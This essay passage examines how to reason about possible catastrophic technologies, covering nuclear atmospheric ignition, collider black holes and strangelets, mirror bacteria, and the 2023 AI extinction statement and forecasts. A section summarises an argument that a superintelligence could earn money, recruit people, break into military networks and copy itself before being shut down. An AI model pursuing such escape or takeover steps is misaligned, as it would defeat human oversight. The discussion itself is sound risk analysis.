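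The urn also leaves out people's ability to control how they develop a technology. Researchers can test a dangerous technology on a small scale, postpone it, or first develop something that protects against it. Bostrom recognises that the order in which technologies arrive matters, and he considers much stronger surveillance and global governance as further protection. Cowen objects, according to the summary in his *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), that people worried about AI are too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state for the sake of a risk that is far from certain. The mere possibility of a catastrophic technology can't justify permanent surveillance. It is a better reason to examine the next technology carefully, which here means examining AI itself.

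### Coffee and other false alarms

Past warnings are also used as evidence. In a 2024 essay on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander discussed an argument he kept encountering, that AI will turn out fine because people once worried about something else and it turned out fine. He was responding to a thread about old fears of coffee, which he called the "coffeepocalypse". He compared the argument to saying that AI is a fish because somebody was once wrong to deny that halibut are fish.

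Alexander tries to improve the argument by considering what it may mean. It may mean that most technologies do not go wrong, but people make the same argument with overpopulation and global cooling, which aren't technologies. It may mean that prophecies of doom have a terrible record, but many of the failed ones predicted mass death rather than the end of humanity, and mass death has often come, as in the Black Death, the Second World War and AIDS. Or the coffee example may be meant to remind listeners of many other panics, such as those over marijuana and violent video games. Alexander answers that they should then also remember the dangers people underestimated, including tobacco, leaded petrol and the opioid OxyContin. To argue from false alarms, we would need to know that they are more common than missed dangers, and he doubts that anyone has counted.

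Alexander found the same fault in an argument from his own side. The computer scientist Stuart Russell likes to recall that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard worked out how to produce one. Alexander had taken this as a useful warning against being sure that superhuman AI is impossible. But it too is a single case of someone being wrong, so it can refute only people who claim absolute certainty, and few people do.

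The strength of an example as evidence also depends on how it was found. Suppose we don't know whether half or nine tenths of past alarms were false. If we pick one alarm at random and it was false, that favours the higher figure by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8 to 1. But someone who goes looking for a false alarm will find one in either case, so the example has a likelihood ratio of 1 and favours neither figure. The coffee thread is an example found by looking. Coffee is also a doubtful example of a false alarm, because rulers had feared that coffee houses would breed revolution, and Alexander notes that meetings in them contributed to both the Glorious Revolution and the French Revolution.

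A fair count of past alarms would be useful, but less reassuring than people might hope. If 95% of serious warnings about new technologies had been false, a new one would still have a 5% chance of being right, which is too high to ignore when extinction is at stake. Every warning of human extinction so far has been wrong, but we could not have observed anything else, because nobody would be left to count the warnings if one had come true.

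### Disputes about history

In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) help explain why the historical record settles so little. The two Georgetown University political scientists argue that disputes over whether AGI will transform society are mainly disputes about the history of technology. They call people who think AGI could soon arrive and change society profoundly "transformationalists", and those who doubt it "skeptics". Both sides have to answer three questions that technical knowledge alone cannot settle: whether non-biological intelligence is possible and recognisable, how far ahead anyone can usefully predict, and whether innovation will speed up, stay steady or slow down.

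The answer to the third question depends on whether innovations outpace bottlenecks, the obstacles that hold innovation back. Technology stagnates if bottlenecks multiply faster than people overcome them, but progress keeps accelerating if innovations come faster and each makes the next one easier. Fisher and Severini describe a long dispute about this between the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who sees exponential growth throughout history, and the forecaster Theodore Modis, who thinks growth follows S-curves that eventually level off.

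This dispute is hard to resolve because exponential growth and an S-curve look alike at first. Suppose one quantity starts at 1 and doubles every year, while another follows an S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000. After four years they stand at 16 and 15.7, a difference that few measurements would detect. After ten years they stand at 1,024 and 506, and the gap keeps growing. Both kinds of forecast have failed. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams predicted that the rate of progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at about 72%, but in the United States it has reached about 92%.

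Fisher and Severini are right that extending any trend beyond the data requires a view about how technology develops, but they go too far when they suggest that these questions may never have answers. Alexander's forecasts rely partly on measurements of how long a task AI systems can complete, and new measurements can show within a year or two that a forecast was wrong. Fisher and Severini deliberately leave aside whether AGI would do good or harm, and on the question they do address, Cowen and Alexander are on the same side. In 2026 Cowen signed a statement which, according to a Cato Institute podcast, held that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years. He and Alexander disagree about which part of history AI will resemble.

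Fisher and Severini also warn that belief in AGI can help bring it about, because governments and companies will race harder to be first if they think it is inevitable than if they doubt it. This matters for the fourth step of Cowen's argument, which he still defends. In a March 2026 column in The Free Press, he warned that America's enemies would not slow their AI development even if the American government did. Later that year, he wrote in the same publication that "not much" could stop AI or slow it significantly. He may be right, but we cannot learn this from the history of the printing press and fire, because how fast AI advances depends partly on how many governments and companies agree with him.

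## Nuclear ignition, particle colliders and mirror life: possibilities that were checked

Examining a specific fear about an invention is a better guide to whether it could end the world than counting past inventions, and scientists have sometimes been able to do this. In the 1940s physicists asked whether an atomic bomb might set the air on fire, and in 1999 and 2008 others asked whether a particle collider might destroy the Earth. In 2024 a group of scientists warned that bacteria made of mirror-image molecules might cause lethal infections across much of the living world. All of them made a vague possibility specific enough for science to examine, as Hansson's second step requires. The physicists concluded that there was no real danger, while the group that studied mirror bacteria concluded that there was.

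### Setting fire to the air

Nitrogen nuclei can fuse and release energy if they are hot enough, and air is mostly nitrogen. Some physicists on the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, wondered whether an explosion could start fusion in the surrounding air. If the fusing nitrogen then heated the air next to it enough to fuse as well, the reaction would spread through the whole atmosphere.

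The historian Alex Wellerstein writes on his Nuclear Secrecy Blog that Arthur Compton, one of the Manhattan Project's leaders, worried at one point that an atomic bomb could set the air on fire, but that several colleagues found persuasive reasons why it could not. By the first test, in July 1945, people were joking about the idea, and Enrico Fermi reportedly took bets on whether the bomb would destroy only New Mexico or the whole world. James Conant, who was watching the test, had expected a shorter flash. When the light seemed to last for seconds, he first thought the air really had caught fire.

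In 1946 Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller set out the case against ignition in a report called "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs". A fire spreads only if it produces heat faster than it loses it, so they compared the two rates. Production depends on how often nitrogen nuclei collide and fuse, and on how much energy each fusion releases. The main loss is through X-rays. As Physics Today's *Manhattan Project astrophysics* explains, the electrons in the hot air give off X-rays, which escape because the atmosphere is transparent to them. Konopinski and his colleagues called the ratio of the two rates the "safety factor":

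safety factor = rate of energy loss ÷ rate of energy production

If the factor is above 1, the hot air cools and the fire goes out.

Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists deliberately exaggerated the danger wherever they were unsure. They assumed that every sufficiently energetic collision caused fusion, which probably overstated the rate at least twofold. Even so, energy losses exceeded energy production at every temperature. But the margin narrowed as the temperature rose, and at around 100 billion degrees the losses were less than three times the gains. Only bombs that "greatly exceed the bombs now under consideration" could produce such heat, according to a passage quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. Konopinski and his colleagues expected that even those bombs would not ignite the atmosphere,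 because in a larger fireball the X-rays would collide with hot electrons on their way out and carry off still more energy.

"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" left open a distant possibility that some less simple kind of burning might sustain itself. It called further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and experiments were lacking. Teller had told Fermi in 1945 that he thought the risk was greater at the first test, when physicists had to extrapolate further from known facts.

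In an article that the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* put online in 2020, the physicist Hans Bethe used a comparison with stars as a separate check. He pointed out that the material around an exploding atomic bomb is much cooler than the centre of an ordinary star, which is about 20 million degrees. Nuclear reactions around the bomb should therefore be less frequent than in a star, where they are slow enough for the fuel to last billions of years.

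Before an underwater test in 1946, Percy Bridgman, a Nobel prizewinner in another branch of physics, complained that the case for running even the slightest risk of such a catastrophe looked "exceedingly weak" to an outsider. He mainly feared that the public would turn against science if it learned that physicists had been careless.

In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood of the Livermore laboratory went further and worked out what a runaway reaction would need. The oceans would have to contain about 20 times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen) as they do, and someone would have to set off a bomb of 20 million megatons, about 400,000 times as powerful as the largest ever exploded. This is more reassuring than a failure to find a danger, because it shows how far real conditions are from dangerous ones.

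None of these calculations gives a probability, but one was later reported. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Compton, wrote that he would have stopped the bomb tests if the chance of global catastrophe had been more than three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, could not see how any meaningful calculation would have produced that number. He asked Bethe about it through an intermediary, and Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. The figure had less support than the comparison of energies, even though a number sounds more scientific than "it could happen".

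### Colliders and cosmic rays

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven smashes gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. In 1999, shortly before it started up, some people feared that it might create a black hole. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a physicist trying to calm that fear seems to have started another by discussing "strangelets", hypothetical lumps of matter that might convert any matter they touched into more strangelets. The physicist Frank Wilczek called such a disaster "not plausible", but the media reported on the idea.

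Brookhaven asked for a review, and Wilczek was one of its four authors, along with Jaffe and Busza. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* examined black holes, strangelets and the possibility that a collision might tip empty space into a different state. If the space we live in is not in its most stable state, such a change would spread outwards at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

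"Review of Speculative 'Disaster Scenarios' at RHIC" suggests that some of the public's anxiety came from confusing total energy with concentrated energy. Hitting a fast pitch in baseball involves far more energy than a collision between two nuclei, but that energy is spread over the whole ball. To assess the risk of creating a black hole, the paper calculates that gravity in a RHIC collision would be weaker than the nuclear force by a factor of about 10²².

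For the other two dangers they could also use evidence from nature. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been colliding with each other and with planets and stars for billions of years. In 1983 Piet Hut and Martin Rees estimated that about 10⁴⁷ collisions comparable to RHIC's had already happened in the part of the universe whose effects could have reached us. None of them had destroyed space. RHIC's operators planned about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions over ten years, which gives a limit on the risk:

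risk < (2 × 10¹¹) ÷ 10⁴⁷ = 2 × 10⁻³⁶

A strangelet disaster at RHIC would require four things to be true: strange matter is stable in bulk, small lumps of it (strangelets) last long enough to be dangerous, a collision can produce such a lump, and the lump has a negative charge, so that it attracts nuclei instead of repelling them. Jaffe and his colleagues gave reasons to doubt each one. They also pointed to the Moon, which has no atmosphere to shield it from cosmic rays. Iron nuclei in those rays have struck iron nuclei on its surface about 10²⁸ times without destroying the Moon.

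The comparison with the Moon is incomplete because a strangelet made by a cosmic ray would be moving fast and might break up before it came to rest, whereas the two beams in a collider meet head-on and could produce a slow one. A second group of physicists, Arnon Dar and colleagues, therefore considered collisions between cosmic rays in open space. Slow strangelets produced there would eventually end up in new stars and make them explode, and astronomers see too few exploding stars for this to happen often. But this argument fails if strangelets last long enough to do damage on Earth but decay before they reach a star.

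Jaffe and colleagues admitted that sufficiently unlikely assumptions could defeat both comparisons. They replied that these assumptions would only remove a reassurance and would not make dangerous strangelets more likely. They were persuaded mainly by the argument that a disaster would require several well-supported pieces of theory to be wrong at once.

### Kent's criticism of the early limits

Kent, a theoretical physicist at Cambridge, did not claim that RHIC was dangerous. He objected to what physicists had said about their limits on the risk. In the first version of their review, Jaffe and colleagues described limits as high as about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". Dar and his colleagues called their own limit, 1 in 50 million, safe and stringent. Kent multiplied such limits by the world's population, then about six billion:

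| Limit on the risk over ten years | Source | Expected deaths if the risk were that high |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10⁻⁸ | Dar and colleagues, main limit | 120 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁶ | Dar and colleagues, slow destruction | 12,000 |
| 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | Jaffe and colleagues, least cautious assumptions (revised) | 0.12 |
| 10⁻⁵ | Jaffe and colleagues, most cautious assumptions (revised) | 60,000 |

No government would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people, so Kent concluded that a limit of 2 × 10⁻⁸ on the risk was not good enough by itself. The leader of a panel that CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, had set up called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the number of deaths, but this is the ordinary way to compare a small chance of a large loss with a smaller, certain loss. After Kent's criticism, Jaffe and his colleagues withdrew their reassuring remarks about the limits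 and relied on theory. Kent was troubled that the American government had authorised RHIC partly on the basis of the first version of their paper, and that, as far as he knew, nobody at Brookhaven had asked the government to reconsider.

He also guessed how able physicists had made the mistake. The Moon's survival rules out a near-certain catastrophe at RHIC, but it does not rule out a risk of 1 in 10,000, and the public needs protection from risks that small too. If cosmic rays should have caused *n* disasters on the Moon on average, the chance that it suffered none is e⁻ⁿ. On the most cautious of the original assumptions, if RHIC were almost sure to destroy the Earth, the Moon should have suffered about 10,000 disasters, and its survival would be all but impossible. If RHIC's chance of destroying the Earth were 1 in 10,000, the Moon should have suffered about one disaster, and its chance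 of surviving would be e⁻¹, or 37%.

These figures are upper limits, so they are consistent with no risk at all, and Kent wrote that the true risk is zero if current theory is right. He wanted people to agree beforehand on how much risk is acceptable, and he wanted experts with no stake in the experiment to join the debate. He suggested a strict limit on the risk of extinction, about 10⁻¹⁵ a year, based on British rules for nuclear waste. Those rules did not accept a yearly risk above one in a million of killing about five people, and he scaled that limit to the world's population.

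Others involved in the decision had considered a much looser standard, which accepts an artificial risk if it is smaller than the risk from asteroids, about 10⁻⁹ a year. Kent answered that an unavoidable danger does not excuse adding an avoidable one. He is right, but a standard of 10⁻¹⁵ also gives little weight to the benefits of research, as he partly conceded. Few technologies could meet it, because people can rarely be that certain.

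### Black holes at the Large Hadron Collider

The fear of black holes returned in 2008 with CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which was designed to reach much higher energies than earlier colliders. Some theories with extra dimensions of space implied that the LHC might produce microscopic black holes. Physicists expected these to evaporate almost instantly, as Stephen Hawking had predicted, but nobody had observed a black hole evaporating.

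Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, gave several reasons to trust Hawking's prediction that tiny black holes evaporate, then asked what would happen if it were wrong. Most of these black holes would start with an electric charge. Cosmic rays would already have been making them for billions of years, and the Earth would have stopped the charged ones, so the Earth's survival shows that charged ones are harmless. But a neutral black hole made by a cosmic ray could fly straight through the Earth, while a slower one from the LHC might stay inside.

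Giddings and Mangano therefore assumed that stable, neutral black holes exist, although they thought this probably contradicted basic physics. How fast one would grow inside the Earth depends on the distance at which extra dimensions begin to affect gravity. If that distance is below about 20 nanometres, a black hole would take longer than the Sun's lifetime to grow to a dangerous size. If it is greater, growth could be faster, but then cosmic rays would have produced black holes in white dwarfs, burnt-out stars dense enough to trap them, and the black holes would have consumed those stars long ago. Astronomers observe white dwarfs that are more than a billion years old, which rules out any distance above about 1.5 nanometres. The safe and excluded ranges overlap, so no dangerous case remains.

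At each uncertain point, Giddings and Mangano chose the less favourable assumption: that black holes would grow as fast as possible in the Earth and as slowly as possible in the stars. But their result applies only to the LHC. In *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production at future 100 TeV collider*, Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016) did a new analysis for a proposed machine with about seven times the LHC's energy.

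### When the safety argument may be wrong

Giddings and Mangano published no probability of disaster. In a talk at Oxford, however, Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), which objects that the chance of an error in the reasoning is far greater than that. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this objection into a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the safety argument is sound. Then:

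P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

P(X | A) is the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound, which is the only figure the argument itself can provide. Suppose that a safety review puts the risk at one in a billion, that there is a one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw in the review, and that the risk is one in a thousand if there is a flaw. The total is:

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶

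The risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the review's figure of one in a billion. Almost all of it comes from the second term, so replacing the review's figure with Mangano's 10⁻⁴⁰ would lower the total by only about 0.1%.

A one in a thousand chance of a flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if readers scrutinised them all as closely as those in leading journals. Errors also happen when the stakes are high. Bomb designers at Los Alamos predicted that the 1954 Castle Bravo test would yield 4 to 8 megatons. They had overlooked a reaction involving one form of lithium, so the bomb yielded 15 megatons, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

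In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the case for its safety also had a flaw. It used the Earth's survival as evidence of safety without allowing for the effect later called the anthropic shadow. They corrected for this using evidence about when planets formed, and still found a risk below 10⁻¹² a year.

The best protection against a flawed safety argument is a second argument that does not share its weaknesses. If each of two independent arguments has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are is one in a million. Ord and colleagues praise Giddings and Mangano for arranging their arguments so that each applies if the previous one fails. But arguments are rarely fully independent, and Kent noted that the comparisons with cosmic rays also depend on physical theory. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical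 bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, recommends having one team make the case for safety and another look for its flaws.

The weakest part of the calculation is the estimate of the risk if the argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues accept that we have very little idea what this risk is, but think it overly bold to put it below 0.15% for the LHC without a substantial argument. One such argument is that a mistake in a safety review does not create a danger. Even if every comparison with the Moon and the stars were worthless, a strangelet disaster would still require all four of its conditions to be true. If each had an independent 1% chance, the risk given a flaw would be 10⁻⁸ instead of 10⁻³. The total would then be about 1.01 in a billion, almost exactly the review's figure. The formula is correct, but how much it raises the estimated risk depends on how plausible the mechanism was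 before the review.

Ord and colleagues ask whether their reasoning forbids dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove beyond all doubt that doing so is safe. They answer that there is no plausible way for a dropped pencil to destroy the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to do so. This is Hansson's test of alternative effects, and a danger without a mechanism fails it even though their method is designed to allow for human error.

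Both colliders have since run for years without harm. We can learn almost nothing from this about which estimate was right, because an uneventful run is nearly as likely with a risk of one in a million as with a risk of 10⁻⁴⁰.

### Mirror life

Many biological molecules can take two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA and RNA from right-handed units. A mirror bacterium would have every such molecule reversed. None exists, and in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in *Science*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) estimated that building one was at least a decade away. They argued there, and in a longer technical report, that nobody should build one.

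Their reason is that living things recognise each other largely by the shapes of their molecules. Bacteria regularly enter the body through small breaks in the skin and gut, and the immune system normally removes them. It might not recognise mirror bacteria, which could then multiply unchecked and kill the host. Plants and other animals might be equally vulnerable. Outside the body, the viruses that attack ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror ones, and many predators might be unable to digest them. Mirror bacteria could therefore spread like an invasive species with no natural enemies.

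Experiments show that mirror proteins resist being cut into the fragments that the immune system uses to identify an invader, and that they do not reliably provoke antibodies. The claim that mirror bacteria could spread through ecosystems is much more speculative. They could not use many ordinary nutrients, which have the wrong handedness, and this might keep them from competing with natural bacteria. Adamala and colleagues acknowledge this but think that many environments contain enough usable food, and that freedom from predators might make up for the remaining disadvantage. They say only that they "cannot rule out" the worst case, lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species.

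Those words sound like the short argument about AI, but here they conclude a longer argument, and critics can challenge each step. For example, most of the case for danger would fail if immune systems turned out to recognise mirror molecules well. Researchers can investigate this with individual molecules, without building the organism. They therefore avoid the problem Hansson saw with polywater, where heeding the warning would have prevented the experiments that refuted it.

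The source of the warning adds some weight to it, because scientists have little to gain from condemning their own research goal. Two of the warning's 38 authors recalled in Think Global Health that some of the group had spent years working towards the technology, and Adamala and colleagues write that most of them were at first sceptical that it could pose major risks. But the group was self-selected and had studied the same analysis, so their agreement does not count as 38 independent findings. They invited others to look for mistakes, and several of them planned meetings for 2025 in Paris, Manchester and Singapore to scrutinise the findings.

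Mirror life has no equivalent of the billions of years of harmless cosmic-ray collisions cited as evidence that colliders are safe. Adamala and colleagues argue that mirror life could not evolve from existing life, because evolution proceeds in small steps and cannot reverse all of an organism's molecules at once. If so, the absence of mirror bacteria from the wild does not show that they would fail there.

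Caution also means giving up little in this case. Mirror molecules may be useful in medicine, but chemists can make them without mirror bacteria. Adamala and colleagues recommend that funders refuse to support work aimed at creating a mirror organism, while most research on mirror molecules and synthetic cells continues. Like putting down Hansson's pistol, this prevents a possible disaster, and people could accept it even if they thought the worst case quite improbable.

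### What AI lacks by comparison

The physicists' most important advantage over AI researchers was an agreed theory. Konopinski and his colleagues could calculate how fast hot air loses energy because physicists already understood radiation. AI researchers have no comparable theory for predicting, from how a system is built, what it will try to do or whether people could stop it.

They could also learn from natural experiments in stars and cosmic rays. The nearest equivalent for AI is Alexander's list of species that gave way to more intelligent ones, but evolution resembles a company training software much less closely than one high-energy collision resembles another.

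The third advantage was that the collider's design was fixed. Giddings and Mangano knew the LHC's maximum energy before anyone switched it on, and physicists had years to repeat the analysis for a larger machine. AI developers release new systems every few months, and nobody knows what the first superhuman system would be like, so an analysis of today's systems may soon be out of date.

These gaps weaken the case for safety and the case for danger. No one can show that the risk from superhuman AI is below 1%, let alone one in a billion, and no one can calculate whether such a system would escape control. The gaps most weaken near-certainty in either direction, because Yudkowsky's 99% estimate and complete confidence that superhuman systems would be harmless both require knowledge of how those systems would behave.

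Some people treat the lack of a safety argument as a reason to expect catastrophe. Ord and colleagues' formula shows why this is a mistake. If nobody has a sound safety argument, P(A) is 0 and the formula reduces to:

P(X) = P(X | not A)

Without an argument from first principles that AI is safe, our estimate of the probability of catastrophe stays where it started. The lack of such an argument is evidence of danger only if we would expect safe AI to have one by now. AI companies have a motive to produce one, but people also use medicines and run economies without being able to prove them safe from first principles, so this evidence is slight.

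*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends acting on rough probabilities. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* before it broke apart in 1986 also had no large statistical trials to rely on. The paper argues that when a choice is unavoidable, experts' imprecise judgements are all we have. It adds that the usual worry about letting tiny probabilities govern decisions does not apply to AI, because the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny. Kent and the collider physicists were arguing about risks millions of times smaller than the percentages in the AI debate, so people who take those percentages seriously do not need a standard as strict as Kent's.

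But the *Challenger* engineers were worried about particular rubber seals, which stiffen in the cold and had shown damage after earlier flights, rather than about space flight in general. Their estimates were rough, but they were judging whether a known part would fail in known weather. People who argue only that AI is new and powerful have not identified any such part, so an expert asked for the probability of a catastrophe has nothing specific to judge.

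Mirror life is a better model for AI than the colliders, because it shows that a warning can be well supported before the dangerous thing exists and without a complete theory of it. Biologists can test mirror proteins, and AI researchers can measure how existing systems behave. How much this evidence supports the warning depends on how closely the things tested resemble the feared ones. A mirror protein in a test tube has the same handedness as one in a mirror bacterium, but nobody yet knows which properties of today's AI systems a superhuman one would share.

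## The 2023 extinction statement and what governments may do about a bare possibility

The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria supported their warning with a long technical report. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which hundreds of AI researchers, executives and public figures signed in May 2023, is one sentence long. It declares that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside other risks to whole societies such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

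The signatories asserted that AI carries some risk of extinction and that reducing it should be a global priority. They did not explain how AI could kill everyone, how likely this was, or what anyone should do about it. Their statement therefore contains the conclusion of the short argument without even its premises that AI is new and powerful.

The Center, a non-profit in San Francisco, kept the text short to encourage discussion. Its staff wrote that people found it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and that a succinct statement might help. They also wanted each worried expert to know how many others were worried. A longer text would have done this less well, because people who agree that AI is dangerous often disagree about why. The Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, told the Australian broadcaster ABC that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are", as Michael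 Vincent reported in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*.

Hendrycks did describe mechanisms elsewhere. Dan Bova's *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI's Threat to Humanity* reports that Hendrycks wrote to a news outlet about "numerous pathways", including the use of AI to create biological weapons deadlier than natural pandemics. The Center's website listed eight kinds of risk. The AI professor Nello Cristianini went through them in Freethink's *If we're going to label AI an "extinction risk"* and found that only the use of AI to make weapons came close to a route to extinction. He thought it was up to the people who made the claim to spell out the others. He also recalled that senators had twice asked Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, for his worst-case scenario. Altman eventually gave an answer nobody could dispute: "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite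 wrong".

### What pandemics and nuclear war add

The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed tens of millions of people, and atomic bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945. AI has not killed people on that scale. None of the three has caused human extinction, but researchers have measured how diseases spread and how much damage a bomb does, so they can work out what a worse pandemic or a nuclear war would involve. Listing AI beside these dangers makes it sound equally well understood, and the signatories gave no evidence that it is.

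Strictly, the comparison concerns only priority. Two dangers can deserve the same attention even if one is much less likely, provided that it would do more harm or has been more neglected. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) went further. Its headline was "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", and it described the signatories as establishing that risk as one of the world's most important problems. Signatures can show only that the people who signed are worried. Hendrycks gave a better argument in the same release, saying that few people had thought about pandemics before COVID-19 and that governments should set up institutions before AI also catches them off guard.

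At least one signatory did not believe that AI could cause extinction. The security expert Bruce Schneier explained two days later, in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, that he had read the sentence as a comparison. He put pandemics, nuclear weapons and AI "in the same bucket" and thought it was asking very little to spend as much effort on AI as on future pandemics. The headlines about extinction surprised him, and he decided he should have paid more attention to the word. We therefore can't treat the signatures as a count of experts who expect, or even fear, human extinction.

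Andrew Ng, another prominent AI researcher, wrote in *Existential Risk? I Don't Get It!* (2023) that he could not see how AI could lead to extinction. He cited past panics about elevators and recorded sound, an argument with the same weakness as the one about coffee. But he respected several of the signatories, so he promised to ask people who might be able to explain the danger. If the statement had included a mechanism, he could have examined that instead of asking around.

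### From a hypothetical threat to a realistic one

In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an article in the magazine Noema, four AI researchers asked what such a mechanism would require (Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, 2023). They granted for the sake of argument that people might build a superintelligence, an AI generally better than humans at almost any mental task. They then considered three ways one species has driven another to extinction: competing with it for resources, hunting it, and changing its environment.

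An AI system does not compete with us for resources, they argued, because we supply its electricity, chips and buildings. It would have no use for a world without people until machines could do all the mining, shipping, manufacturing and repairs. It could not hunt us either, unless somebody gave it control of weapons of mass destruction. As for the environment, people decide how many data centres to build and how to power them. Each of these developments would be a visible checkpoint at which people could intervene. A threat that is now hypothetical would become realistic if, for example, companies automated whole supply chains or governments built autonomous biological weapons.

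This list is useful because both sides can use it to decide what to watch. The first item is the weakest. A superintelligence that needed people to maintain its power stations would have a reason to keep them alive, but the fate of the power stations would not deter a system that misjudged its own needs or a terrorist using AI to design a disease. To show that less intelligent species can destroy more intelligent ones, Richards and his colleagues also point out that the spread of land plants may have helped cause a mass extinction in the Late Devonian period. This example doesn't help their case, because the plants would have done so without hunting anything or planning to.

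Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, object that most of the checkpoints come too late. They argue that a superintelligence could earn money on financial markets, persuade people to work for it, break into military networks and copy itself to other computers before anyone switched it off. This reply depends heavily on how they define superintelligence. A system that greatly exceeds people at persuasion and planning would by definition be hard to stop, but it doesn't follow that anyone can build one.

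Their argument about the earlier checkpoint, the decision whether to build such a system at all, does not depend on that assumption, but it works only if people can recognise a dangerous system in advance and agree not to build it. Swoboda and colleagues point out that new abilities have surprised developers, who still understand little about how their systems work. When the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called for a six-month pause in March 2023, no leading company joined. Richards and his colleagues assume that we will know in advance when the danger is becoming serious, and they offer no evidence for this beyond the list.

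### Whether the warning distracts from other harms

Richards and colleagues also objected that talk of extinction may itself do harm. Legislators can pass only so many laws, researchers can study only so many problems, and people tend to focus on whatever others are discussing. If extinction by AI becomes a global priority, they argued, surveillance, biased decisions, disinformation and the effects of AI on workers will receive less attention. They did not want research on extinction to stop, but they denied that extinction by AI belonged in the same rank as pandemics and nuclear war.

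Swoboda and colleagues tested this charge by dividing it into four claims about the debate's effects: more hype and investment, more influence for technology executives, companies that talk about the future instead of the present, and politicians who do the same. They found little support for any of them. Investment in generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like) grew almost eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than the debate. In 2024 the governor of California signed several bills on deepfakes and similar problems but vetoed one about catastrophic risks. Swoboda and colleagues also cite a 2023 analysis by Erich Grunewald, who found that public interest in AI ethics and funding for organisations that work on it had grown or held steady.

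This is decent evidence that present harms continued to get attention. It is weaker evidence that talk of extinction did not distract from them, because attention to them might have grown faster without it. One of the paper's authors also works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the subject, although readers can check the examples.

The charge is more convincing when two concerns require opposite rules. Richards and colleagues mention limits on publishing AI models for anyone to download. Such limits might keep careless people from getting a dangerous system, but they could also make AI less transparent and help a few companies dominate the market. A legislator who cares about both problems has to choose between them even if she has time for both, and how she should choose depends partly on how likely extinction is.

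### Why Narayanan and Kapoor distrust the numbers

Forecasters have tried to estimate that probability. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should ignore these estimates. They do not object to forecasting in general, but they say a state owes people a justification when it restricts their freedom, and they know of only three ways a forecaster could provide one.

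A forecaster could extrapolate from past cases, as a car insurer does, but there is no suitable reference class for extinction by AI. People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with many deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

The forecaster could also calculate from a theory, which works for asteroids. Astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin the world's harvests. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and government. Joseph Carlsmith divides the question into steps and gives each a probability, which makes the guesses easier to inspect but does not turn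 them into measurements.

That leaves personal judgement, which we might trust if the forecaster had a good record. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no record could show skill at this kind of question. One problem is that success at predicting elections may not carry over to something so different. Another is that the usual scores hardly penalise people who exaggerate rare dangers. The Brier score, for example, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true probability is *p* and the forecaster says *q*, the average extra penalty is:

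(*q* − *p*)²

A forecaster who gives a disaster a 1% chance when the true probability is one in a million overstates the danger by a factor of ten thousand, but loses only about 0.0001 points. Saying 60% when the true probability is 50% loses 0.01 points, a hundred times as much. So a forecaster who is slightly better at ordinary questions can have the better record while greatly overestimating every rare disaster.

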